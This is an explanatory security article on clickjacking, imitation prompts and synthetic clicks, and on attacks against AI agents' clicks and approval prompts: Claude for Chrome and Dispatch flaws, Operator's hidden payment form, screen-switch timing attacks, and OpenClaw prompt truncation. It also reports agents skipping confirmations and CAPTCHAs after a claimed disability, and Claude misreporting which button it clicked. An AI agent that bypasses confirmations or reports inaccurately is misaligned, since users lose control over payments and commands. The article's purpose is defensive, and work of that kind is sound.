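The two people who detected the attack had customised their computers so that real windows opened in an unusual size or position. One of them had also expected this kind of attack and had suggested testing the window by dragging it out of the browser.

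Many websites open a small window where people can sign in through Google, Microsoft or Apple, and this window is now a popular target for criminals to fake. In 2022, a researcher known as mr.d0x described an attack that draws a fake sign-in window inside the page, and called it "browser-in-the-browser". Kaspersky's *Browser-in-the-browser attacks* reports that attackers have since begun using it.

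### What an attacker gains from a false prompt

Clicking an imitation "Allow" button grants nothing, so imitations are most useful to an attacker when the user has to type something. A fake login window collects a password that the attacker can use elsewhere. The PIN for an Estonian ID card is less useful by itself, because the attacker also needs the card or control of a computer with the card inserted.

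A fake permission prompt can still help an attacker get a real permission. Lawrence explains that a site cannot ask again once a user clicks "Block" on the browser's real prompt, but it can show an imitation any number of times. When the user clicks "Allow" on the imitation, the site immediately triggers the real prompt. The user can still refuse, but the site makes its one real request only to users who have just agreed to the imitation.

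Some imitation prompts work just by frightening people. Chromium's guidance mentions technical support scams that display false browser warnings so that visitors will think their computer is infected and pay for help.

Several defences give the genuine dialog something a page can't copy. Windows darkens the whole screen behind some of its security prompts, whereas a page can darken only its own area. Lawrence's favourite idea, which came from Tyler Close, was for the browser to identify each site in a way unique to the user. An attacker who didn't know what that user normally saw couldn't imitate it.

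All these defences rely on the user stopping when a familiar sign is missing, and the Estonian results suggest that many people would not. It is safer not to enter the PIN on screen at all. Kasenurm prefers a card reader with its own keypad, which sends the PIN straight to the card. A page could still display a PIN box, but this would look odd to anyone used to typing the PIN on the reader.

### What isTrusted shows

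Web pages have a partial defence against synthetic clicks. When a person or program clicks a button, the browser passes the page's code a record called an event. Each event has a flag called isTrusted, which code can read but not change. In a discussion of the standard that defines the flag, Ito quotes the rule that it is true if the browser dispatched the event and false otherwise.

The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because a script can cause the browser to dispatch an event. JetBrains' *isTrusted*, which reproduces MDN's description, gives these examples:

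| What happens | isTrusted |
|---|---|
| A person clicks a button with the mouse | True |
| A script builds a click event and sends it to the button | False |
| A script calls the button's built-in click function | False |
| A script moves the focus to a text box | True for the resulting focus event |

van Kesteren (2016) could find no simple principle behind these results. Almost every event that the browser dispatches counts as trusted, and the click function is a notable exception. Ian Hickson, who edited the HTML standard, gave a practical reason for the exception in a 2014 reply to a bug report, which was to stop scripts from using the function to open pop-up windows. Internet Explorer 11 marked such clicks as trusted at the time, according to the same report. WPT's *HTMLElement#click*, part of a set of tests that browser makers share, now requires the flag to be false.

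If a click's `isTrusted` property is true, the click came through the browser and was not created by a script on the page. This does not prove that a person clicked, because software can also send input through the operating system, as Android accessibility apps do when they press buttons. The browser cannot reliably distinguish this input from a physical click. Operating systems therefore need their own restrictions. Since Vista, Windows has blocked programs with low privileges from sending most kinds of input messages to the windows of programs with higher privileges.

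The flag also doesn't indicate what the person saw. It would be true for every click captured by the Twitter worm, DoubleClickjacking or a false cursor.

### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension, which lets the AI model Claude read and operate web pages in the user's browser, had a security problem in 2026 because it lacked an isTrusted check. In April the security company LayerX found that other extensions could give Claude instructions through Anthropic's website, claude.ai. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed and described it as a confused deputy problem. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside requests to nine preset tasks.

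Another company, Manifold Security, then found that a rogue extension could still start those nine tasks, as The Hacker News reported in July. Claude's extension watched claude.ai for clicks on a certain button and opened a side panel with the matching task loaded. It did not check isTrusted, so any other extension that could run scripts on claude.ai could add the button to the page and click it in software.

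Three of the tasks were practice exercises, and three used the websites of DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three involved reading the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document and its comments. According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* (2026), one task had Claude look for promotional emails and click their unsubscribe links.

In its default mode, Claude displayed an approval box before reading anything, and the user had to click it. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in that mode. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran without any prompt, and the rating rose to 9.6.

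The approval box is an obstacle, but it may not make the user suspicious. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* warns that the victim may see only a normal-looking interaction or a brief permission prompt. Even if the box describes the task accurately, it could mislead a user who assumes their own action started it.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day but closed it because an earlier report about ClaudeBleed already covered the underlying problem. Anthropic said the earlier report "remains open pending a complete fix", yet it was marked as resolved before 9 June. The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found the flaw still there.

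Manifold also found that the side panel skipped all permission checks if its address contained a particular setting. Only Claude's own extension could open the panel at such an address, so Anthropic classed the finding as informative and closed it too. Manifold worried that a future bug might let an attacker supply the address, which would let the forged-click attack run without the approval box.

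Neither problem had a patch on 14 July, and no public report of one seems to have appeared by 5 December 2026. Anthropic may have fixed them without announcing it. It kept developing the extension, which left beta in late August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026).

Manifold proposed a single line of code that would reject clicks made by scripts. It would be well worth adding, but an extension that can change claude.ai could probably get around it by making the button invisible and placing it over something the user wants to click, as hostile pages did with password managers' menus. The user's click would be genuine, so it would pass the check. The underlying problem, as Malwarebytes points out, is that Anthropic's May patch changed what could be asked without changing who could ask it.

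### A script that pressed "Allow"

An attack published in November 2026 used synthetic clicks on the approval prompts themselves. Claude Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, a program that can run commands on their computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman (2026) found that an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai could also reach Dispatch, so an extension that controlled the website could send tasks as the user.

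In the demonstration, a script sent Claude a request to install a software package. When Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, the script sent a reassuring message in the user's name. The permission prompts appeared on the web page, where the script checked for an "Allow" button every second and clicked any it found. Claude installed the package, which opened the computer's calculator to show that the attack had worked, but a malicious package could have stolen files.

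The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports no real attacks. Anthropic accepted the finding as valid in May but closed it as a duplicate of a problem the company had already found. According to the researchers, Anthropic later said it planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October. According to the help page in early November, Dispatch was closed to new users, but some existing users could keep it "for now".

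Checking isTrusted on the "Allow" button would have blocked this script, but it might not have stopped the attack, because Weizman found that the extension could also reach the interface through which Dispatch receives commands. If that interface also accepted approvals, an attacker could send one without clicking anything. Weizman concludes more broadly that a logged-in web session does not prove that the user authorised a command on their computer.

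Both Claude attacks require the victim to have a rogue or compromised extension that can run scripts on claude.ai. Such an extension is already dangerous because it can read the user's conversations there, and the AI agent increases the danger by giving the extension a route to the user's email or files. Other products have similar weaknesses. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes researchers using one extension to take over AI features in five products, including Chrome and Edge, and in some cases to reach files and sensors.

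### Four ways to get a false confirmation

A real, fully visible prompt that a person clicks can still describe the action falsely. Neither isTrusted nor a visibility check would detect this. The best defence is for the program that carries out the action to write the description itself, which is why Chromium keeps websites' own explanations out of its permission prompts.

Attackers can combine these methods, as when a site follows an imitation prompt with the real one, but each requires its own defence:

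| Attack | What the user sees | What the program receives | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt | Something else in the prompt's place, or a prompt with important parts covered | A real click from someone who did not see the true prompt | Frame restrictions, visibility checks and obscured-touch filtering |
| Imitation prompt | A false prompt that looks genuine | Nothing, because the click and any typed secret go to the attacker | Signs that a page cannot copy, or a separate device for entering secrets |
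| Synthetic click | Perhaps nothing, or a real prompt that closes by itself | A click that no person made | Checking isTrusted, and keeping the prompt where other software cannot reach it |
| Misdescribed action | The real prompt with a false or incomplete description | A real click from someone who agreed to something else | A description written by the program that will carry out the action |

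## AI agents that click on covered or changed controls

AI agents now use the same web pages and apps as people, including confirmation dialogs. Hidden controls, and controls that change just before a click, can mislead agents too, but agents look at the screen differently from people and much less often.

### From screenshot to click

A computer-use agent operates ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, describes the loop it follows:

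1. The agent's software takes a screenshot.
2. An AI model examines the picture and works out the next step of the task.
3. The model returns an action, such as a click 140 pixels from the left of the screen and 247 from the top.
4. The software sends the click, takes a new screenshot and starts again.

When an agent picks a click position from a screenshot, the click goes to whatever is in front at that position when it arrives, which may differ from what the screenshot showed. Some browser agents instead receive a text outline of the page's structure, with or without a screenshot, and choose an element by its reference number.

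Target display integrity means much the same for an agent as for a person, because a transparent frame is also invisible in a screenshot. An agent that reads the page's structure might find the frame, but it may also act on things no person can see. In *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), agents that relied on page structure never clicked banners whose buttons existed only as pictures. When the researchers added descriptive text off the screen, the three models clicked in 9, 10 and 10 out of 10 runs.

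A false cursor should have little effect on an agent that chooses a position directly. Pointer integrity can still fail if the agent picks a control by reference number and the number belongs to a different control from the one it intends to click. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote a product review that imitated an entry in the agent's outline. The fake entry described a "Read More" button but gave the reference number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent summarising the reviews would try to click "Read More" and buy the product instead. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Google's Antigravity and a browser agent called Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which used random reference numbers that an attacker couldn't guess.

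Agents differ from people most in temporal integrity. Xu timed ten tasks on a Linux desktop with Claude Opus 4.6 choosing the actions, and the delay between screenshot and click averaged 6.51 seconds, ranging from 3.18 to 13.23. A bait-and-switch attacker can make the switch at almost any point in that delay, whereas with a person the switch has to happen just before the click.

Input delays like those in Chrome and Firefox would not help. If a dialog appears one second after the agent's screenshot, it will have been on the screen for five and a half seconds, on average, when the click arrives. A 500-millisecond delay will have ended long before then, so it won't block the click even though the agent has never seen the dialog.

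### Operator and the hidden payment form

In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Microsoft researchers Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) tried clickjacking on Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked in a web browser. They built a mock blog with one visible button, "Enter the blog", and lined it up exactly with a hidden payment form from another site. They then asked Operator to enter the blog and summarise the latest post. Operator clicked the button without first asking the user to confirm, and the click submitted a simulated payment in a logged-in session.

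This looks like a failure of target display integrity, as in the Twitter worm, because the button and the hidden form were already aligned in the set-up the researchers describe. They attribute the failure to the gap between looking and clicking, during which a page may change, but a faster agent would have clicked the same button, and so would most people.

This was a single constructed scenario, and the paper gives no success rate. OpenAI has since introduced mitigations. The researchers say similar attacks worked on several internal agent systems but don't identify the systems, so it is hard to judge how general the weakness was. Frame restrictions would still protect a real payment site from this attack.

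### Changing the screen after the agent has looked

Xu tested attacks that do depend on timing. They assume that the attacker's program is already running in the user's desktop session, perhaps as a malicious app or browser extension. The program has the user's ordinary privileges and can't alter the agent or its instructions. One second after the screenshot, it changed the screen:

| What appeared | Clicks captured, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
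|---|---|---|---|
| A window filling the screen | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| A small window over the target button | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| A transparent layer over the web page | 100% | 91% | 100% |

The agent could click only on the full-screen window. Claude did not click on the banner in the corner or the warning box in the middle of the screen.

The small window was more deceptive. Claude saw a normal checkout page and chose the position of "Place Order", but a window labelled "Confirm Transfer $9,999" covered the button before the click arrived. Claude then reported that it had clicked "Place Order". Qwen missed the window only because it aimed slightly lower, and an attacker who knew this could move the window.

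Each figure comes from 45 attempts, but the second and third attacks used variations on a single checkout page, so the percentages are weak evidence about other screens. The threat model also assumes a program with so much access to the desktop that it could often do harm without the agent's help.

An attacker who controls only a web page can also exploit the delay. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine specially built pages and five real websites. Seven agents failed every test. The other three selected page elements instead of positions, which protected them from pop-ups and shifting layouts. Their clicks landed on the intended button even if it had moved, and did nothing if it was gone.

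All ten failed when the button stayed in place but its effect changed. In one test, the user told the agent to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 when it clicked.

### Checking again before the click

Xu's proposed defence takes a second screenshot immediately before the click and compares it with the first. It cancels the click if the area around the target looks different, if more than 0.2 percent of the rest of the screen has changed, or if a new window has a suspicious title. With Claude as the agent, the defence stopped every opaque-window attack and added less than a tenth of a second.

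Even with the check, the transparent layer captured 44 of 45 clicks, because it has no visible pixels and the two screenshots therefore match. The check stopped the other click only by coincidence, because of ordinary flicker in the browser.

Xu saw no false alarms in 30 runs without an attack, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, 0.2 percent of the pixels is only about 4,100, so a chat notification or small video advertisement could cancel a legitimate click.

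Jiang and colleagues monitor the page's structure and the sizes of its elements instead of its pixels. Their check blocked the attack in all 14 tests, each run ten times, whereas a written warning to the agent about changing pages made no measurable difference. The page can still change in the 0.13 seconds or so between the check and the click, but that is much shorter than the roughly ten seconds the agent spends planning. The main drawback is that busy pages change constantly for harmless reasons, and each change may interrupt the agent.

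They suggest that browsers could close the remaining gap by letting an agent attach a condition to a click, such as the identity and position of the intended button. The browser would discard the click if the condition no longer held.

Xu also recommends checking the page structure, which might detect the transparent layer when it appears. But both methods detect only changes, so they would miss a hidden form that was in place before the first screenshot, as in the Operator case. Chrome's visibility tracking is more useful here because it does not depend on a change or on who is clicking.

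### Decoy icons

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, tested whether models could find the right button on a cluttered screen. They pasted harmless icons from real apps onto screenshots, without covering the correct button. An AI model proposed icons and positions that might cause confusion, and kept adding more for up to five rounds of three attempts. An attack succeeded if the model under test clicked anywhere outside the correct button. These are five of the 19 models they tested:

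| Model | Missed the button, random icons | Missed the button, chosen icons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8% | 32–33% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 8% | 33–34% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23% | 51–52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 87–89% |

The ranges cover two sets of icons, each designed to confuse a different model. The last row is based on only about 100 of the 885 screenshots, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the rest wrong even without decoys.

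The rates are high partly because one miss in any round counts as a successful attack. In the first round, Claude missed the button on only 7 to 8 percent of screenshots. A miss can also land somewhere other than the decoy, which Claude clicked about 15 percent of the time.

This experiment tests perception more than it tests hidden controls. The correct button stayed in view, nothing moved after the model looked, and the click would have landed where the model aimed, so all three conditions of context integrity held. They also held in some of the games that led people to click a visible Like button. The icons were part of a picture, so clicking one did nothing. An attacker would need a way to put them on a live screen, and a more capable model might ignore them.

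Agents can also fall for cruder distractions, such as pop-ups that a person would recognise and dismiss. In an experiment described in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), agents clicked such pop-ups 86 percent of the time on average, and telling them to ignore pop-ups did not help.

### Planning before looking

Another approach hides the screen from the part of the agent that makes decisions. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an agent in which one model writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for things that might go wrong. A second model looks at the screen only to answer questions written into the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible and where its button is.

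This gives strong protection against injected instructions. If a hostile page contains an instruction to email the user's passwords to a stranger, the agent can't follow it unless the plan includes that step. But the agent also becomes less capable. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, the system completed 57 percent of the tasks that Claude had managed by itself, even with five attempts at each.

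The answers to the plan's questions can still be false. Many websites show cookie notices, so a browsing plan usually includes a step for closing them. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertising banner. The second model mistook it for a real one and returned its position, and the agent, following its plan exactly, clicked through to the attacker's site. The researchers call this attack Branch Steering because the attacker chooses among branches that the plan already contains.

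Two additional checks did not reliably stop the attack. The first compared the click with the page's structure. It exposed fake notices in simple image banners, which the structure labelled "Advertisement", but not in banners that let the advertiser supply code, because there the fake notice replaced the label. The second used another model to inspect the screenshot, but it could not reliably reject fake notices without also rejecting real ones.

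Planning in advance would not have prevented the Operator payment either. The plan for that task would have been to find the "Enter the blog" button and click it, which is what Operator did. A plan determines which clicks the agent attempts and in what order, but the effect of each click depends on what is at that position on the screen.

### When the agent can press "Allow"

An agent that can close a cookie notice can often press "Allow" or "Pay" too. The program behind the dialog may be unable to determine whether the agent or the user clicked, and Jones and colleagues found that the logs in their test did not distinguish Operator's click from the user's. Checking isTrusted does not solve this, because an agent's clicks can pass that check.

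A click on a dialog meant for a person therefore no longer shows that a person agreed, only that someone, or software acting with that person's authority, pressed the button. The person may have agreed beforehand, as when someone asks an agent to start a video call and presumably expects it to turn on the camera. But asking for a summary of a blog is not agreeing to a payment, and the payment site receives the same click whether or not the person agreed.

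An agent's caution is a weak substitute for the user's agreement. In further tests by Jones and colleagues, an agent went past confirmation prompts and CAPTCHAs after reading that the user had a motor impairment. Adding "you don't need to ask" to the instructions could also stop it from asking for confirmation.

Jones and colleagues recommend labelling every action an agent takes and making the user authenticate again before payments or account changes. Reauthentication helps only if the agent can't complete it. A password saved in the browser would add little, while a fingerprint or a PIN entered on a separate device would require the user to be present.

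An agent would be of little use if the person had to scan a fingerprint for every cookie notice. A more practical rule would let agents close or refuse dialogs freely, since a mistaken refusal usually does little harm, but leave granting access or spending money to the person. The person could approve these actions in the original dialog or through a prompt from the agent.

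## Approval prompts shown by AI agents

An approval prompt is a confirmation dialog in which an AI agent asks a person to permit an action, such as sending a payment or running a command. The agent may be following instructions that an attacker put on a web page to mislead it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls such instructions the main new threat to browsers with agents. Chrome asks the user for confirmation partly to guard against them. An attacker who has misled the agent therefore still needs the user's approval, which gives them a reason to redress the prompt.

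The argument that attackers can do this has three premises:

1. The prompt shares a screen with a party that wants the action approved.
2. The agent's software treats a click on the prompt as authority to act.
3. The software cannot tell what the person saw.

If all three premises hold, someone who can alter what surrounds the prompt can obtain an approval the user never meant to give. One premise holds for nearly every product, which is that a click or keypress counts as authorization. Whether the other two hold depends on where the prompt appears.

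### Where current products ask

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a separate computer with its own cookies and logins, while the user follows the task in a conversation on the web or a phone. ChatGPT asks for confirmation in that conversation before making a payment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Because the prompt appears outside the remote browser, a hostile website can't draw over it, but the site could still attempt clickjacking if the user takes over the browser and clicks on the site directly.

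ChatGPT's desktop app has a built-in browser, where the user and the agent work on the same live page. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* states that ChatGPT asks before purchases there too, and that instructions from a website cannot authorise a sensitive action. OpenAI has been moving users to these products from its Atlas browser. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work* stated that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026.

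Google's Gemini in Chrome agent works in a tab of the user's browser. A picture in Google's *The new era of browsing* shows a request for the user to act in Gemini's side panel, next to an Expedia booking. A notice also appears at the top of the browser when the user must complete a step, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. For a payment, Gemini may ask the user to take over the tab and finish the transaction.

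Chrome does not guarantee a prompt before every payment. It checks a fixed list before letting the agent open certain banking and medical sites, but it relies partly on AI models to recognise sensitive actions. For purchases, Parker therefore promises only that the agent "will try to pause".

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes prompts in the extension's side panel, in Claude Cowork (an agent for general office tasks) and in Claude Code (an agent for programming). One version of the side panel offers "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" and "Deny", so a misplaced click could permit many actions instead of one. Claude still asks separately before downloading a file or entering sensitive information. The guide prohibits it from making purchases.

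None of these guides describes a prompt inserted into the website's own page, which would be the easiest kind to attack.

### Testing the premises in six places

| Where the prompt appears | Who could interfere with the display | What the software can learn about what the person saw |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted into a website's page | The website | Very little that the website cannot falsify |
| Browser side panel | Other programs' windows, but not the website | Nothing reliable about windows on top of it |
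| Local web control panel | Any website that can load it in a frame | Whether page content covers it, in browsers with visibility tracking |
| Phone screen | Other apps, through overlays or animations | On Android, whether another app's window covered it |
| Desktop dialog | Other programs on the computer | Only what the operating system reports about other windows |
| Terminal | Any program that writes to the same terminal | Only which keys arrived |

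All three premises hold for a prompt inserted into a website's page. The page could make the prompt invisible while it still accepted clicks, as hostile pages did with password managers' menus. An extension could put the prompt in its own frame to stop the page from pressing the button or changing the text, but the page could still make the whole frame transparent or cover a payment amount.

The argument is much weaker for a prompt in a side panel, because a website can't draw in the panel or hide the real cursor once the cursor has left the page. The website may still influence when the prompt appears, because the agent asks for approval at a certain step and the website controls how many steps there are. Chromium warns that a site may be able to make a browser prompt appear exactly where and when the user is about to click.

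A side panel can also create a timing problem even without an attacker. If the agent asks about each action in turn, the "Allow" button may appear in the same place each time. A user who double-clicks "Allow" on a request to open a page could also approve the next request before reading it.

Some agents run on the user's own computer and provide a control panel as a web page. Even if the panel's address works only on that computer, a website open in the user's browser can try to load the panel in a frame, because the browser runs on the same computer. If it succeeds, the panel is exposed to the same attacks as any other framed page.

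On a phone, the interference comes from other apps. An app that can draw overlays could cover the real amount with a false one, and a hostile app could try to open the agent's approval screen with an animation that keeps it nearly transparent. Android gives developers more information than the other systems do about whether something is covering their app, so the third premise is weaker here, but only if the agent's developer uses that information.

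Other programs can draw over a desktop dialog. Websites cannot, but they may be able to make the dialog appear. For example, OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, accepts links that start a task and shows a confirmation dialog before starting it. Browsers usually ask the user before passing such a link to another program, which makes it harder for a website to time the dialog precisely.

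Although a terminal has no transparent frames, all programs in it write to the same area of text, and their output can include control codes that move or erase text already on the screen. The user answers prompts with the keyboard, and keypresses wait in a queue. If someone presses Enter twice while a command is running, the second press may answer a prompt that had not yet appeared.

### Keeping control panels out of frames

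OpenClaw's fix makes its control panel send both headers that forbid framing. The fix includes an automated test that fails if either header is missing, so a later edit is less likely to remove the protection by accident.

The same change affects how the panel chooses which copy of OpenClaw to control. A link to the panel can include the address of a different copy, perhaps on another computer. To prevent clickjacking, according to the documentation, the panel now accepts such an address only if the panel is the topmost page in its window. Without this rule, a hostile page might have framed the panel, supplied an address and tricked the user into clicking to accept it.

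It is unclear how much an attacker could have done before the change. The panel keeps its access token, which works like a password, in the browser's local storage. Current browsers generally give a framed page separate storage for each site that frames it, so the panel might have loaded without the token, much as SameSite cookies leave a framed page logged out. The headers were still worth adding because their protection doesn't depend on how each browser handles storage.

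Software that customers need to embed in their own sites cannot forbid all framing. AI Squared, a platform for building AI apps and agents, lets each customer keep a list of approved sites and uses it to build a frame-ancestors rule for the apps that customer publishes. Browsers then refuse to show those apps in a frame on any other site.

The list can include exact addresses, wildcards and patterns. An administrator can approve every subdomain of a company's site with one entry, but a careless pattern can also approve an outside site, as US Bank's did. Exact addresses are better for an app that can approve payments, even though someone must update the list whenever an address changes.

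### Approving only part of a command

An approval prompt can mislead users without being covered if it omits part of what they are approving. OpenClaw's dialog for links on macOS showed only the first 240 characters of a message but ran the whole message when the user clicked "Run", according to NVD's *CVE-2026-26320 Detail*. An attacker could put a harmless request in the visible text and a harmful one after it. OpenClaw fixed the dialog in version 2026.2.14.

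VulDB's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot/Moltbot up to 2026.2.13 clickjacking* classifies this flaw as clickjacking, but the flaw was in OpenClaw's own display, and no hostile page had altered anything around the dialog. Comparing the dialog with a clean copy would have revealed nothing wrong, as with the permission line that users had to scroll to see. On a strict reading, however, target display integrity failed.

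OpenClaw's command approval prompts had a similar flaw. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2 July 2026) explains that the prompt could shorten a very long command while the program kept the full version. The user might see only a harmless beginning and approve it, and OpenClaw would then run the whole command. GitLab rates the severity at 8 out of 10.

NVD's *CVE-2026-53829* (2026) notes that the attacker had to be an authenticated user, so an arbitrary website could not exploit the flaw. The danger depended on who could request commands and who could approve them. Version 2026.5.18 fixed the flaw. For people who had not yet upgraded, Miggo's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9*, a fuller copy of the advisory, recommended not approving unusually long commands.

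Three other advisories, GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp* (2026) and GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026), report that the command OpenClaw ran could differ from the one a person had seen or approved. In the case OSV describes, OpenClaw now ties each approval to the exact command it will run and shows a simplified version only as a secondary preview.

In any approval prompt, the user agrees only to what they had a fair chance to read. If a developer shortens a command to fit the window, a click should not count as approval of the full command. When the whole command doesn't fit, the prompt should let the user scroll through it and keep the approve button inactive until they reach the end. If a command is too long for anyone to check, that is a reason to refuse it or break it up.

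### Consent pages for agent tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. A client, usually the program that runs the agent, connects to an MCP server, which provides the tools. Some servers pass requests on to another company's service, such as an online calendar, and these servers can become confused deputies.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can bypass a consent screen when an AI agent connects to a service, such as a calendar, through a proxy server. All requests reach the service under the proxy's identity, and the service sets a cookie recording that the user has approved the proxy. If an attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gets the user to open a link, the service may recognise the cookie and skip its consent screen. The attacker then receives access without the user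 having had a chance to refuse.

The guidance therefore requires the go-between to show its own consent page for each new client. The page must:

- name the client that is asking;
- list the specific permissions it wants;
- show the address that will receive the access tokens;
- protect against cross-site request forgery; and
- forbid framing, with either frame-ancestors or X-Frame-Options.

Cloudflare's *Securing MCP server* includes example code that sends both headers. Other Cloudflare instructions require the page to show the hostname that will receive the tokens, and note that every client can register itself. An attacker can presumably also choose the client's name, so the hostname is more reliable than the name, and it is the line an attacker would most want to cover.

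The rule against framing does not stop DoubleClickjacking, which loads the page in its own window. The Model Context Protocol does not require an input delay on the consent page, so developers who want to block this attack have to add one themselves.

MCP also has a rule for installing servers on the user's own computer. Some programs let people do this by clicking a link, which could contain a harmful command. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires a dialog that shows the exact command "without truncation" and warns of the danger. Visual Studio Code and Cursor, two popular code editors, already had consent dialogs for installation. The rule covers only installation, but applying it to every command would have prevented OpenClaw's shortened prompts.

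### Choosing defences for a payment prompt

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a $480 invoice from Northgate Plumbing. The invoice is on a hostile web page, which misleads the agent into proposing a $4,800 payment to someone else. The approval prompt correctly reads "Send $4,800 to R. Vane, account ending 9034?" A user who reads this will refuse. The attacker therefore needs to hide the text or capture a click before the user reads it.

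| Defence | What it prevents | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidding frames | A website hiding the prompt in a frame or covering the amount | Almost none, unless other sites need to embed the prompt | Attacks that open the prompt in its own window |
| Drawing the prompt outside the page | The website covering, restyling or pressing the prompt | Users must look away from the page, and developers need a panel, app or second device | Imitation prompts, and windows from other programs |
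| A short input delay | The prompt appearing under a click that has already begun | About half a second per prompt | Covered text, and users who are distracted or willing |
| Hiding overlays | Another phone app covering the recipient or the amount | Harmless chat bubbles also disappear | Transparent opening animations on unpatched phones |
| Rejecting synthetic clicks | A script on the page pressing "Approve" | Some automation and accessibility extensions may stop working | Misdirected real clicks, and input sent through the operating system |
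| Showing the full action | Approval of a shortened description | A larger prompt that takes longer to read | A false description, and approval out of habit |

A developer whose prompt for approving actions such as payments appears inside other people's web pages should move it to the browser's side panel or the user's phone. The page can still show a notice that the agent is waiting, as long as the notice has no button that grants permission.

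A side panel prompt already benefits from being outside the page. It should also have an input delay so that a double-click on one request doesn't approve the next. It should reject synthetic clicks and display the full amount and recipient. A script in another extension could still exploit the panel if it accepts tasks from outside, as happened with Claude for Chrome.

A local control panel should first forbid framing, which takes little effort and stops the most direct attack. An input delay is the next most useful addition, because a website may be able to open the panel in a new window halfway through a double-click.

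On Android, the app should hide overlays while the payment prompt is open and ignore taps until the prompt has finished appearing. Marking the prompt as sensitive also keeps most apps with accessibility access from pressing its button. For large payments, Android Protected Confirmation would be better still on phones that support it.

For a desktop dialog, the delay should restart whenever the window comes to the front, as it does in Firefox. Chromium also advises developers not to select the accept button by default, so that a stray press of Enter can't accept the request.

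A terminal prompt should remove control codes from any text it displays and discard keys pressed before it appeared. For a payment, it could ask the user to type the amount instead of the letter "y". Typing the amount takes a few seconds, and a user expecting to pay $480 has a good chance of noticing if the prompt asks for 4800.

Wherever the developer places a payment approval prompt, the amount and recipient it shows should come from the program that will send the money. If a web page has misled the agent about where the money is going, the agent's summary might still show "$480 to Northgate Plumbing" when the payment would go to someone else. The program should also reject the payment if any detail changes after the user approves it.

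Gemini asks the user to take over, which avoids some of these problems because the user sees the checkout page and presses the final button there. But the website again controls most of what is on the screen, and could cover parts of a framed payment form as the false food-bank page did. The user then depends on the payment service's defences instead of the agent's.

### Known attacks

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone using clickjacking against a real victim's agent prompt. VulDB listed no available exploit for OpenClaw's 240-character dialog. The closest cases are demonstrations, such as the script that pressed Claude's "Allow" buttons with synthetic clicks instead of deceiving a person.

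The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such attacks are not happening, because a victim who found an unexpected payment would probably blame the agent. The log would show that the user had approved it. Agent prompts are also new, and their frequent design changes make it harder for an attacker to predict where a button will be.

### Does an attacker need the prompt?

One objection is that an attacker who can interfere with the prompt could usually do something worse. A malicious program on a desktop computer can often read the user's files, change the agent's settings or imitate the user's input, so the attacker has little reason to cover a dialog and wait for a click. OpenClaw's developers partly accept this reasoning. According to GitLab, they treat installed plugins and intentional local execution as trusted unless these cross a separate security boundary.

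Attackers have sometimes had an easier route than UI redressing, even without a program on the machine. Security Boulevard's *Latest OpenClaw Flaw Can Let Malicious Websites Hijack Local AI Agents* (2026) describes ClawJacked, a flaw that Oasis Security discovered. It let any website take full control of a developer's OpenClaw agent without a click or an extension. A header that forbids framing would not have helped. Miggo's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* lists a fix in version 2026.2.25, which checks the origin of more browser connections.

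The objection is strong for desktop dialogs and terminals, where most programs run with all of the user's privileges, but much weaker for web pages and phones. Browsers prevent one website from controlling another, and phones restrict what apps can do to each other, so an attacker there may need the user's click. ClawJacked was serious because it broke that separation, and OpenClaw has since fixed the flaw. As developers block attacks that need no click, the approval prompt becomes a more attractive target.

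Developers should therefore fix flaws like ClawJacked first. They should still protect web and phone prompts against redressing, but on a desktop, an elaborate defence against overlays would add little if the malicious program drawing them could also edit the agent's list of approved commands.

### Does habit matter more?

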